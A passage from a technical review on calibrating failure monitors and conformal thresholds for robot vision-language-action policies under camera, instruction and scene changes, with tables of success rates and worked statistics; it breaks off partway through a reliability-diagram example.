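Changing the camera's position or angle can sharply reduce a policy's success. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered LIBERO in seven ways and found that modest changes to the camera or the robot's starting pose could cut success from 95 per cent to below 30 per cent. The effect depends on which camera moves and on the policy. In tests by Hwang and colleagues, turning the external camera by 10 degrees left X-VLA with 10 successes in 120 trials, while turning the wrist camera by the same angle left it with 113. The same turn of the wrist camera cut π0.5's successes from 108 to 63.

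The task matters too. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of π0.5 on a real robot with three synchronised cameras. One learned from all three views in the ordinary way, and the other was also penalised whenever it predicted different actions from two views of the same moment. They then ran ten attempts per task from each of the three training camera positions and from three new ones, giving the policy one external image at a time and no wrist image.

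| Task | Training | Known camera positions | New camera positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a laptop lid | Ordinary | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Close a laptop lid | With penalty | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Put a battery in a box | Ordinary | 25 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Put a battery in a box | With penalty | 26 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Take headphones off a stand | Ordinary | 25 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Take headphones off a stand | With penalty | 24 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

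From the highest of the new camera positions, the ordinary policy closed the laptop lid eight times out of ten but never succeeded with the headphones. The lid is large, and contact with it guides the hand, whereas lifting the headphones requires lining up the gripper with a thin band that some of the new views partly hide. Pooled over the three tasks, the policy's success rate fell from 89 to 53 per cent, which is too low for the lid and far too high for the headphones. A calibrator fitted to the pooled attempts would make the same errors unless its score distinguished between the tasks.

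Training with the penalty made the policy less sensitive to the camera, and a larger test in simulation confirmed this. Over 4,797 attempts with altered cameras, a policy trained only on the original view succeeded 17 per cent of the time. Ordinary training on many views raised this to 80 per cent, and training with the penalty raised it to 87 per cent. When Huang, Wei and colleagues withheld part of the range of camera positions from training, the penalty still helped at new distances and sideways angles, but at a new height the policy did worse than with ordinary training. They did not compute a failure score, so their experiment does not show how a monitor would have behaved at any of these positions.

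Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, fitted a linear classifier to OpenVLA's internal activations to recognise the last steps before a failure. They used rollouts in which a black rectangle covered part of the image. In failed rollouts of that kind, the classifier scored a step shortly before the failure higher than another step 97 per cent of the time. When they instead slid the image sideways to imitate a shaking camera, the figure for the unchanged classifier fell to 69 per cent, where chance is 50 per cent. Because the classifier ranked the steps less accurately, moving the threshold could not have restored both error rates.

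The 97 per cent is probably too high, since Mahato and Ren used the same tasks, starting states and random seed for fitting and testing. Moving a real camera would also change the perspective, which sliding an image does not. They set a threshold at the 95th percentile of the step scores from rollouts with unaltered images. On those same rollouts, it produced 3.3 separate warnings per attempt. They did not report how often it produced warnings with the shaking camera.

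### Another cup, another background

The most direct real-robot test of reusing a threshold in a new setting comes from *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*. Its monitor makes small random changes to the policy's weights and measures how much the resulting action predictions differ. The policy had learned from 50 demonstrations to put a green cup in a box. The threshold was the highest score from 20 successful green-cup rollouts, based on a tolerated false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The monitor then used the same threshold on 50 rollouts with a black cup, of which 30 succeeded and 20 failed.

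A failed black-cup rollout scored higher than a successful one 86 per cent of the time. At the threshold, the balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged) was 82.5 per cent. The study does not report the two error rates separately, but with 20 failures and 30 successes, only four combinations of whole-number counts give this average.

| Missed failures | False alarms | Chance of at least this many false alarms if the new cup left successful scores unchanged |
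|---|---|---|
| 7 of 20 (35%) | 0 of 30 | 100% |
| 5 of 20 (25%) | 3 of 30 (10%) | 21% |
| 3 of 20 (15%) | 6 of 30 (20%) | 4% |
| 1 of 20 (5%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 0.6% |

The last column comes from ranking all 50 successful rollouts, 20 green and 30 black. At least three false alarms occur only if the three highest scores all belong to black cups. If colour makes no difference, the chance of that is (30 × 29 × 28)/(50 × 49 × 48). The reported figure is consistent with either chance or a real effect of the black cup. In the first two rows, the false alarms could easily be due to chance. In the last row, the black cup would almost certainly have raised the scores of successful attempts, and the promised rate of 5 per cent would have become about 30 per cent.

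A simpler monitor, which measures how unfamiliar the policy's features are, did better, with a balanced accuracy of 90.8 per cent. That score could mean either three missed failures and one false alarm or one missed failure and four false alarms. Operators of a packing line that can tolerate only one kind of error would need to know which combination occurred.

The same study reused thresholds on altered versions of LIBERO, with 500 rollouts for each. After a change of background, a monitor that measures the distance to familiar features ranked failures above successes 95 per cent of the time. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone, was only 68 per cent. The study marks cases in which either share was below 40 per cent, and this is one of them, so the other share must have been at least 96 per cent. The threshold therefore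 either missed more than 60 per cent of failures with hardly any false alarms, or stopped more than 60 per cent of successes while missing hardly any failures. Because the ranking was so good, a better-placed threshold would have kept both error rates well below 60 per cent.

### The same task in other words

Changing a single word in an instruction can decide whether a robot succeeds, even when the task is the same. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) told π0.5 to "switch on the stove" in simulation, and it succeeded in all 50 attempts. With "switch on the hot plate", it succeeded in one. Ordinary wording can fail too. "Turn on the stove" worked in 6 per cent of attempts, while "fire up the stove" worked every time. Watts and Cui searched for such extreme pairs, so the typical effect is smaller. On tasks from the policy's last stage of training, deliberately convoluted instructions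 cut success from 97 to 47 per cent. On other tasks, where the policy succeeded about half the time, wording made no clear difference.

In other experiments, rewording the instruction had little effect, apparently because the policies tended to ignore it. Fei and colleagues report this of the models they tested, and *Colosseum V2* (2026) suggests the same may be true of the ACT policy, whose success rate changed by less than 1 per cent when instructions were paraphrased. In the same benchmark, however, π0.5 with two arms lost 64 per cent of its successes with paraphrased instructions, nearly as many as the 72 per cent it lost with no instruction. A policy that ignores its instruction can look robust until someone asks for a different task in a familiar scene. It may then carry out the old task smoothly, and a score based only on how unfamiliar the images look would stay low.

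A policy's robustness to visual changes does not predict its robustness to reworded instructions. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found success rates between 51 and 82 per cent when instructions were paraphrased, and the policy that ranked second for visual robustness ranked fifth for paraphrases. Engineers therefore have to test wording separately.

Where the monitor reads its features may also matter. In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), researchers gave the policy a paraphrased instruction and replaced a single internal feature just before the last block of the action network. This removed 97 per cent of the difference in the predicted actions and raised success from 60 to 96 per cent. The researchers concluded that the language part still carried the right task but the action part mishandled it. A monitor attached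 to the language part could therefore miss the failure, though the experiment did not test one.

The best evidence on calibration under reworded instructions comes from VLAConf. Huang, Gu and colleagues tested it on LIBERO-Plus and on LIBERO-Pro, another altered version of LIBERO. They report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the monitor's confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). A monitor that always outputs the overall success rate s scores s(1 − s), so a useful monitor has to score lower. The table gives some results for OpenVLA-OFT, a faster variant of OpenVLA.

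| Change | Success rate | Brier score for always stating that rate | VLAConf before the first movement | VLAConf halfway through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New camera position | 3% | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.008 |
| Reworded instruction | 71% | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0.031 |
| New background | 50% | 0.250 | 0.251 | 0.061 |
| Altered objects | 65% | 0.228 | 0.226 | 0.050 |

Before the arm moved, the confidence was no more accurate than using the overall success rate as the prediction. Halfway through the rollout, it was much more accurate. But the halfway point of a successful rollout is half the time until success, which isn't available while the robot is still working. Failed rollouts usually run to the time limit, so their halfway point comes later and the highest score so far has more steps to rise. This could account for part of the improvement.

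Huang, Gu and colleagues refitted the Platt curve for each altered version, so these results show that the score can still be useful after a change if engineers recalibrate it. The results don't show how well an old calibrator would have worked.

Even a refitted curve can be overconfident. On LIBERO-Pro tasks with paraphrased instructions, π0.5 succeeded in 96.6 per cent of attempts. Halfway through the attempts, VLAConf had a Brier score of 0.034, the same as a constant confidence of 1 would get. Its average negative log-likelihood was 0.94, compared with 0.15 for a constant confidence of 96.6 per cent. If that loss came entirely and equally from the few failures, VLAConf gave each one a failure probability of about one in a trillion.

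Huang, Gu and colleagues attribute this to a few overconfident predictions, which probably occur because failures are scarce. Fifty calibration rollouts at this success rate contain one or two failures. If these happen to score higher than every success, the best-fitting Platt curve is infinitely steep, and every later rollout gets a confidence near 0 or 1.

Reworded instructions can also help build a monitor. Zollo and Zemel average a policy's confidence over several wordings of the same instruction. To judge a calibrator fitted on one wording, engineers would have to freeze it and record outcomes under another.

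### Calibrators carried from simulation to real scenes

In *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues (2026) fitted calibrators for two vision models from a search-and-rescue robot. They used simulated images of a disaster-training arena, then applied the calibrators unchanged to photographs of a physical copy of the arena. The outcomes are correct or incorrect labels rather than completed tasks.

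One model classifies patches of terrain as ground, grass, gravel or wood. Without a calibrator, its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 39 percentage points in simulation and 40 on photographs. Platt scaling reduced the gap to 5 points in simulation and, with the same fitted curves, to 7 on the photographs. The calibrator worked in both settings because the model was about equally overconfident in each.

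The other model outlines materials and objects in the image. Its uncorrected gap was 45 points in simulation but only 3.5 in the photographs, because there it labelled fewer and easier pixels. It labelled only 1 per cent of the pixels in the photographs, down from 6 per cent in simulation, and 98.5 per cent of those labels were correct, with a confidence close to 1.

The calibrator from simulation made this model's calibration much worse. It used temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Because the model had been far too confident in simulation, the fitted constant was 19, which greatly lowered its confidence. In the photographs, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew to 64 points, with an average confidence of about 34 per cent for labels that were nearly always right. The 52 simulated and 72 real test images,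 all from one arena, are too few to establish how common either result is, but they show that a frozen calibrator can remove most of one model's calibration error and create a large error in another.

### Too few failures and too few thresholds

Of the robot experiments above, only the black-cup test used a carried-over threshold on hardware, and it had 20 failures. If the monitor missed five of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the missed-failure rate would run from 11 to 47 per cent. If it missed 25 out of 100, the interval would still run from 18 to 34 per cent. A policy that fails once in ten attempts needs about 1,000 attempts to produce 100 failures, which explains why most researchers turn to simulation.

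Simulation can provide many attempts, but the rates it gives may differ from those on a real robot. *Colosseum V2* compared simulated and real results on five tasks and found that simulation reproduced the general effect of each change but did not accurately predict the real robot's success. Simulation can therefore show that a change is dangerous, but it is not accurate enough to set a threshold that should give 5 per cent false alarms on a particular packing table.

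*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) sets its thresholds using data from normal operation and warns that their error rates may no longer hold if hardware wears, sensors drift or the environment changes. In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) retrained OpenVLA so that its action probabilities ranked failures better, but lists calibration, alarms and domain shift among the things still untested. Engineers therefore have no published error rate for most combinations of policy, monitor and new setting, and have to measure their own.

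## Choosing regimes and calibrating each one from few trials

Engineers who measure their own error rates have to decide which rollouts to group together. A company with three camera models, four grippers and five sites has 60 combinations. Calibrating each one on 19 successful rollouts, the fewest that allow a 5 per cent false-alarm guarantee, would take 1,140 successes. A single threshold for all the combinations needs far fewer, but the false-alarm rate at one site can be much higher than 5 per cent even when the overall rate is 5 per cent.

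### Drawing the boundaries

The most practical boundaries between regimes are recorded facts such as the camera model, the gripper and the site, because the robot's software can read them and look up the matching threshold before the arm moves. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, set a separate threshold for each task and camera view on the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot for research. Their monitor learns how the camera image normally changes in response to the robot's commands, and its score rises when the real image departs from that pattern. It caught 95.6 per cent of 320 failures with the wrist camera, but only 46.2 per cent with a fixed camera. Choosing the fixed camera's thresholds afterwards to allow a full 5 per cent false-alarm rate raised this only to 48.8 per cent, so the weakness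 was in the score and a different choice of regimes would not have fixed it.

Recorded facts omit conditions that nobody logs, such as evening light or a worn gripper pad, and contain little information about the task. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, drew boundaries by task family instead. They tuned a monitor for OpenVLA separately on each of four groups of ten LIBERO tasks. The tuning covered nine settings, including the length of the time window and the weight of each part of an action, and typically used 50 rollouts. They then chose the threshold that maximised the share of failures caught minus the share of successes flagged. This balances missed failures against false alarms but doesn't guarantee a limit on either error rate. Because so many settings were fitted to 50 rollouts, engineers would need new rollouts to measure the actual error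 rates.

Tasks in the same family can also behave differently. Closing a laptop lid and lifting headphones off a stand are both short tabletop tasks, but new camera positions hardly affected the first and ruined the second.

Whether settings can share a threshold depends on the upper end of their scores. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) shows that pooling groups causes no mismatch if their scores have the same quantile at the chosen level, even if the scores differ elsewhere. Engineers can check this by applying one setting's threshold to 20 successful rollouts from another. Suppose they merge the settings if at most two of the 20 trigger an alarm. They will merge 92 per cent of the time if the second setting's true false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, 40 per cent of the time if it is 15 per cent, and 8 per cent of the time if it is 26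 per cent. Twenty rollouts therefore usually reveal large differences but often miss moderate ones. The check also needs failed rollouts, because the threshold could miss failures if scores are lower in the second setting.

### Learning regions from the inputs

Local conformal calibration divides the inputs into regions and gives each region its own threshold. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) uses an algorithm to find the regions. The paper simulates a simple vehicle on ground with slippery patches, which amplified its movements by 30 per cent. At each step, a model of the vehicle on normal ground predicted an area that should contain its next state 90 per cent of the time. With one threshold for all ground, the next state fell outside the predicted area in 28 to 38 per cent of cases on slippery patches. This almost never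 happened on normal ground, where the predicted areas were 40 to 53 times larger than necessary.

Marques and Berenson's method compresses the camera's view of the ground ahead into six numbers and adds the vehicle's speed and command. A decision tree then splits the data where doing so most reduces the variation in prediction errors, and each final branch gets its own threshold. They used 70 per cent of the data to build the regions and the other 30 per cent to set the thresholds. Using the same data for both would break exchangeability, because the tree would have fitted its regions to those errors. On maps that contributed no calibration data, the failure rate was 6 to 10 per cent on both kinds of ground.

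This worked because ice was equally slippery on every map and because data were plentiful. Each calibration set held between 176,000 and 242,000 steps, and every branch of the tree had at least 300 steps. A robot arm produces only one highest score per rollout, so a few dozen rollouts can support two or three regions at most. Recorded facts are usually a better way to define those regions.

A guarantee for every individual camera image would be better still, but Marques and Berenson cite a proof that no finite calibration set can provide a non-trivial one, because images almost never repeat exactly. A second world could differ from the real one only for images almost identical to the current one, where successful rollouts would have extremely high scores. The calibration rollouts would almost certainly be the same in both worlds, so the procedure would choose the same threshold. To keep the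 false-alarm guarantee in the second world, that threshold must be above any possible score. The same argument applies to every other image, so the arm can never stop, except perhaps at random in 5 per cent of attempts. Engineers can avoid this by assuming that similar images give similar scores, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

### The group-wise procedure

Statisticians call calibration by group Mondrian conformal prediction, after the painter's grids of rectangles. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, give the formulas, which for a robot lead to five steps:

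1. Write a rule that assigns each rollout to one group, using only facts known before it starts. Fix the rule before looking at any calibration scores.
2. Run the policy in each group and note the highest failure score of every successful rollout. Let n_g be the number of successes in group g.
3. Compute k_g = ⌈(n_g + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where δ is the tolerated false-alarm rate, and take the k_g-th smallest score as the group's threshold.
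4. If k_g is larger than n_g, mark the group as uncalibrated.
5. In operation, look up the group before each attempt and use its threshold.

The ranking argument behind the ordinary guarantee now applies within each group. A new successful rollout from group g triggers an alarm with probability at most δ, provided it is exchangeable with the calibration rollouts from that group. The groups may differ in any way.

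The rollouts should come from the policy, even though demonstrations are easier to obtain. Huang, Cai and colleagues found that the median score of successful policy rollouts was 2 to 8 per cent lower than that of human demonstrations, with less spread. A threshold set on the demonstrations would probably have been too high.

### Why 19 successes, and what they leave uncertain

For δ = 0.05 and 18 successes, (n + 1)(1 − δ) is 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there are only 18 scores. With 19 successes the product is exactly 19, so the threshold is the largest score. In general, the minimum number of successes is ⌈1/δ⌉ − 1, which is 9 for δ = 0.1 and 99 for δ = 0.01.

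Huang, Cai and colleagues used exactly 19 successful rollouts per task for calibration. They tested the wrist-view monitor on 20 further successes for each of the four tasks, and it raised two false alarms in 80 rollouts. Both came from the task of placing a ring over a post, where the observed rate was 10 per cent. This is weak evidence of a problem. A task produces two or more false alarms whenever the two highest scores from its 39 successful rollouts both fall among the 20 test rollouts, and the chance of that is (20 × 19)/(39 × 38), or 26 per cent.

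The guaranteed 5 per cent false-alarm rate is an average over calibration sets, and *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) gives the distribution around it. In terms of false alarms, if the threshold is the l-th highest of n continuous scores, the true rate follows a Beta(l, n + 1 − l) distribution. If the threshold is the highest of 19 scores, the true rate exceeds r with probability (1 − r)^19. This probability is 0.05 when r is 14.6 per cent, so one calibration set in 20 yields a true false-alarm rate above that.

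| Successful rollouts | Threshold | Average false-alarm rate | Rate exceeded by one calibration set in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | highest score | 5% | 14.6% |
| 59 | third-highest | 5% | 10.3% |
| 99 | fifth-highest | 5% | 9.0% |
| 59 | highest score | 1.7% | 5.0% |

*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) argues that users need a guarantee for the one predictor they have, because an average over hypothetical calibration sets is of little use to them when the set is small. The last row of the table gives this kind of guarantee. Engineers who use the highest of 59 scores can be 95 per cent confident that their own threshold's false-alarm rate is at most 5 per cent. However, this threshold is higher, so it misses more failures. In the earlier example with bell-shaped score distributions, the highest of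 59 scores would miss about half of all failures on average, compared with about a third for the highest of 19.

These figures describe chance variation within one regime. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the Beta distribution may not hold after a shift, so the 14.6 per cent figure does not account for the effect of a new camera.

### How many failures to collect

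Because the threshold depends only on successes, engineers can use every failure from the trials to test it. If the true missed-failure rate is m, the chance of catching all of 20 failures is (1 − m)^20. This chance falls to 5 per cent at m = 13.9 per cent, so catching all 20 gives a 95 per cent upper bound on m of about 14 per cent. One miss raises the bound to 22 per cent. Lowering the bound to 5 per cent requires 59 failures without a miss.

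How long this takes depends on the policy. The table gives the average number of attempts.

| Policy's success rate | For 19 successes | For 20 failures | For 59 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38 | 40 | 118 |
| 80% | 24 | 100 | 295 |
| 95% | 20 | 400 | 1,180 |

The policies of Huang, Cai and colleagues succeeded in 50 to 100 per cent of undisturbed attempts, depending on the task, so collecting 19 successes would take 19 to 38 attempts. As policies improve, it soon takes more attempts to collect enough failures than enough successes.

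Engineers can save time by inducing failures, but these may be easier to detect than natural ones. Huang, Cai and colleagues induced 230 of their 320 failures, for example by opening the gripper or freezing the camera image. The wrist-view monitor missed 1.3 per cent of these and 12.2 per cent of the 90 that occurred naturally. Engineers should therefore use natural failures to judge whether a regime passes, though they can use induced ones to find which kinds of failure the monitor misses.

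### Separate or common thresholds

A common threshold can meet its target on average while missing it in every regime. In the earlier bell-curve example, a new camera raises all scores by 1. If each camera supplies half of the successful rollouts, a common threshold of 2.34 gives 5 per cent false alarms overall.

| | Old camera: false alarms | Old camera: missed failures | New camera: false alarms | New camera: missed failures |
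|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds | 5% | 25% | 5% | 25% |
| Common threshold | 1% | 51% | 9% | 16% |

The common threshold misses half of the failures with the old camera, and collecting more rollouts would not help. The rarer a regime is, the higher its false-alarm rate can be. If a regime provides a share π of all successful rollouts, its false-alarm rate can be as high as δ/π, because all the false alarms might occur there. For δ = 5 per cent, the upper limit is 10 per cent in a regime with half of the successful rollouts and 50 per cent in a regime with a tenth of them.

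*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives an equivalent bound in a study of Alzheimer's disease. The researchers predicted a range for each patient's future test results and counted an error whenever a result fell outside its range. In large groups, the common threshold did worse the more extreme a group's prediction errors were relative to the rest, as the bound suggests. The paper's small-cell law describes a different problem with separate thresholds. When a group has too few patients for the guarantee, the researchers use its largest score as the threshold instead of an infinite one. The average error rate for a group of n patients is then 1/(n + 1) whatever the target, which is 20 per cent for four patients and 10 per cent for nine. For one model at the 5 per cent target, the law's predictions differed from the observed rates by an average of 0.2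 percentage points across 1,346 small and large groups.

Both problems appear in their results for patients who scored above 4 on a dementia scale from 0 to 18. The target error rate was 5 per cent, but across 40 visits the error rate was 12.5 per cent with the common threshold and 27.5 per cent with a separate one.

Zhong and colleagues fixed this by dividing the patients into ten parts, training a model for each part on other patients, and scoring each part with its own model. Pooling these scores raised the typical group from about 17 calibration visits to 78, and the error rate for patients above 4 on the dementia scale fell to 5 per cent. Robot engineers could do the same with rollouts they would otherwise use only to train the monitor, since the monitor is usually small enough to train ten times. However, the formal guarantee is weaker and allows roughly twice the target error rate.

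Rafe and Das provide the main evidence against separate thresholds. They predicted 4,591 Americans' answers, on a five-point scale, to how they expected AI to affect society, and used conformal prediction to produce sets of answers that should contain the true one 90 per cent of the time. They divided people into 12 groups by race and education, each with 32 to 355 calibration cases, and repeated the experiment on 100 random splits. With their strongest model and a common threshold, the error rates of the best and worst groups differed by 13.5 percentage points on average. Separate thresholds increased the gap to 14.7 points and made the sets slightly larger.

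Much of the gap is noise, because Rafe and Das measured it within each split, where the smallest groups have only about 30 test cases, and then averaged over splits. When they averaged each group's error rate over the splits first, the gap under a common threshold was only 5.6 points. The study is therefore consistent with the guarantee for each group, which also holds only on average over calibration sets, but it shows why separate thresholds may not help in any single deployment. With 32 calibration cases and a 10 per cent target, the true error rate of a separate threshold has a standard deviation of about 5 points, as large as many of the differences between groups that separate thresholds are meant to remove.

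For robots, regimes often differ by much more than that. A new gripper or camera can change the false-alarm rate by 20 percentage points or more, in which case even a threshold set from 19 rollouts is likely to be an improvement. If two sites have the same equipment and similar objects, a common threshold is probably more accurate until each site has about a hundred successful rollouts.

### Partial pooling

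Partial pooling places a regime's threshold between its own estimate and the common one. Rafe and Das use

t = w·t_g + (1 − w)·t_all, with w = n_g / (n_g + 50),

where t_g is the group's own threshold and t_all is the common one. With 19 rollouts, w is 0.28 and the result stays close to the common threshold. With 200 it is 0.8. In their survey, this reduced the gap between groups to 13.3 points, slightly below the 13.5 of the common threshold, which is too small a gain to settle the matter.

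*Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) states when pooling reduces the error of an estimate. Replacing a group's own estimate entirely with the common value helps exactly when

(θ − c)² < v,

where θ is the group's true value, c is the common value and v is the variance of the group's own estimate. In the bell-curve example, the highest of 19 scores has a standard deviation of about 0.5. The common threshold is 0.3 below the right value for the new camera and 0.7 above the right value for the old one. Full pooling therefore gives a more accurate threshold for the new camera and a less accurate one for the old.

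Partial pooling does not guarantee the false-alarm rate in each regime. If the separate thresholds in the example were exactly right, the formula with n_g = 19 would give about 8 per cent false alarms with the new camera, and the arm would still miss 43 per cent of failures with the old one. The constant 50 is also a choice, and engineers with many regimes can test several constants by holding out some rollouts from each regime and checking which constant best predicts the false-alarm rates on those rollouts.

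Zhong and colleagues use the larger of the group's threshold and the common one, so a group's threshold can be raised but never lowered. They do this because a larger threshold always makes an error less likely in their study. On a robot, a larger threshold prevents false alarms but misses more failures. With the old camera, the rule would select the common threshold and miss 51 per cent of failures, so it suits robots only where false alarms are more serious than missed failures.

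A calibrator can also borrow from other regimes, though the evidence comes from a language model. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) tested a model that chooses from a list of options. Its confidence was on average 22 percentage points too high on questions with 12 options and 5 points too low on questions with three to five. Applying one correction to all question types increased the overall gap between confidence and accuracy from 7 to 17 points. A separate one-parameter correction for each type reduced the average gap per type from 14 to 7 points.

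The one-parameter correction worked nearly as well with 10 labelled answers per type as with more, while Platt scaling, which has two parameters, needed about 20. When Khan and Misri tested on a collection of questions left out of the fitting, the gap was 10 points, so some of the benefit didn't carry over. Their questions were synthetic, and another language model labelled them.

For a robot with few rollouts, a similar approach would be to fit the slope α of the Platt curve on data from all regimes together and fit only the constant β separately for each regime. This is exactly right when the regimes differ only in their success rate, and an approximation otherwise. It also avoids the infinitely steep curves that can result from having only a handful of failures.

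### Calibrating on deliberately altered rollouts

Engineers can also widen a regime by calibrating on a mixture of conditions. In SAFECAST, Rajaprakash and colleagues start from SAFE, a detector that computes a failure score from the policy's internal features and compares it with a threshold that varies over the rollout. They add distracting objects or reword the instructions, run the policy again, and add the new rollouts to the detector's training set, its calibration set or both.

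The calibration-only variant isolates the effect on the threshold, because its score comes from a network trained only on the original rollouts. Rajaprakash and colleagues report the F1 score, 2pr/(p + r), where p is the share of alarms that are right and r is the share of failures caught. They averaged it over nine conformal levels (tolerated false-alarm rates) from 10 to 90 per cent. The test rollouts had larger changes than the calibration rollouts, including new objects and tasks on the real robot. π0 is the predecessor of π0.5, and π0-FAST is a variant of π0.

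| F1 score | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real | π0-FAST, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing failure | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Altered rollouts in calibration only | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Altered rollouts in training and calibration | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

Changing only the calibration set improved F1 over SAFE by 0.004 to 0.04, but on both real-robot policies the score was still lower than that of a rule that always predicts failure. Such a rule would make the robot useless by stopping every attempt, but it catches every failure and is right most of the time when more than half of the attempts fail. F1 favours this rule because it doesn't count the successful attempts that a monitor correctly allows to continue. An F1 score of 0.75 is therefore no evidence of a good monitor when most attempts fail.

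The average also includes levels that few operators would choose, such as a tolerated false-alarm rate of 90 per cent. At 5 per cent, the calibration-only variant scored between 0.004 and 0.05 lower than SAFE on all four policies. This is probably because successful rollouts in altered scenes have higher scores, which raises the threshold. With a higher threshold, fewer successes trigger false alarms, but more failures are missed.

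Rajaprakash and colleagues also report an improvement in ROC-AUC, for example from 0.26 to 0.34 on the real robot with π0. ROC-AUC usually means the chance that a random failure scores higher than a random success, which is 0.5 for guessing. They instead plotted the false-alarm rate and the share of failures caught at each conformal level, and measured the area under the curve through those points. By this measure, always predicting failure gets 0, and the area can't exceed 0.4 if the levels produce false-alarm rates only up to 40 per cent, however well the scores rank failures above successes.

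A value of 0.34 is therefore not worse than chance, and an increase doesn't necessarily mean a better ranking. The calibration-only variant uses the same kind of score as SAFE, so its gain must come from the thresholds, either because they cover a wider range of false-alarm rates or because they change differently over the rollout.

Pooling more varied rollouts did not necessarily help. Rajaprakash and colleagues' detector generally did worse when the pool included other lighting, table textures and sentence structures than when it included distracting objects and simple rewording. Calibrating on a mixture also gives no guarantee for any one condition. For π0 on the real robot, the calibration pool had 14 successes under original conditions and 9 under altered ones. The total of 23 exceeds the 19 needed for a 5 per cent guarantee, but that guarantee would hold only if future successes came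 from the same mixture.

In one of their results, a monitor trained in simulation and calibrated on altered real rollouts had an F1 score of 0.52 with π0, compared with 0.48 for one trained and calibrated only on real data. Both are below the 0.73 for always guessing failure, so neither was ready for use, but the comparison suggests training the monitor on simulated rollouts and saving scarce real ones for calibration.

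### What to do in an unrecognised regime

If the camera, gripper, site or task family doesn't match any calibrated regime, the robot should decline the task or work under supervision until engineers calibrate the new regime. An unusual shift in the policy's image features is a reason to do the same, even when all the recorded facts match. The software needs an explicit rule for this because the conformal formula gives an infinite threshold when there are too few successes.

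Borrowing a threshold from other regimes is justified only if the new regime resembles a random draw from the same population. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) treats whole groups, here regimes, as exchangeable and can use a few observations from the new one. For an entirely new regime, the counting argument applies to regimes instead of rollouts, so a 5 per cent guarantee needs at least 19 earlier regimes. That guarantee holds only on average over new regimes, and it fails if engineers add regimes for a particular reason, such as a customer having unusually fragile glasses.

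During supervised operation, a person watches every attempt while the monitor records its scores and raises no alarms. After 19 successes, engineers can set a threshold and test it on the failures collected so far. The supervisor should step in only when damage is imminent. If the supervisor mostly interrupts attempts that look risky but would have succeeded, the calibration set loses its highest scores, so the threshold will be too low and cause extra false alarms.

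Engineers can compare the cost of supervision with the risk of failure. Suppose a call to a person costs 1 unit, a broken cup costs 10, and a fifth of attempts fail. With 5 per cent false alarms and 25 per cent missed failures, a calibrated monitor calls someone in 19 per cent of attempts and a cup breaks in 5 per cent, so the average cost is 0.69 per attempt. If all scores in the new regime are lower by 1, as in the earlier example, the old threshold misses 63 per cent of failures and the average cost rises to 1.34. Having a person attend every attempt costs 1.00 per attempt, if that person always prevents the breakage.

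With these numbers, supervising the first attempts is cheaper than using the old threshold if the chance of such a shift is above about 48 per cent. Some operators may reasonably risk using the old threshold for paper cups. If a breakage costs 50 units, even the calibrated monitor would cost 2.69 units per attempt, which is more than supervision. The robot should then keep its supervisor until the policy or the monitor improves.

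## What expected calibration error measures and what it hides

Once engineers have a calibrator for a regime, they need to check whether attempts with 80 per cent confidence succeed 80 per cent of the time. They usually summarize this with expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and success rate. A low ECE doesn't show that confidence is higher for attempts that succeed than for those that fail. If engineers compute ECE over several regimes together, a low value also doesn't show that confidence matches the success rate in any of them.

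### From a reliability diagram to one number

ECE comes from a reliability diagram, which plots success rate against confidence. Drawing one for the cup arm takes four steps:

1. Run the arm on attempts that played no part in fitting the calibrator. Record each outcome and the confidence at a fixed moment, such as just before the first movement.
2. Sort the attempts into bins by confidence.
3. For each bin, compute the average confidence and the share of attempts that succeeded.
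4. Plot one point per bin, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and success rate on the vertical axis.

With perfect calibration, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from random variation. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, advises placing each point at the bin's average confidence rather than its midpoint, because the confidences may cluster at one end of the bin.

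The numbers here are invented and cover 200 attempts.

| Confidence | Attempts | Average confidence | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 20 | 0.40 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 40 | 0.65 | 60% | 0.05 |
| 0.75 to 0.9 | 60 | 0.85 | 80% | 0.05 |
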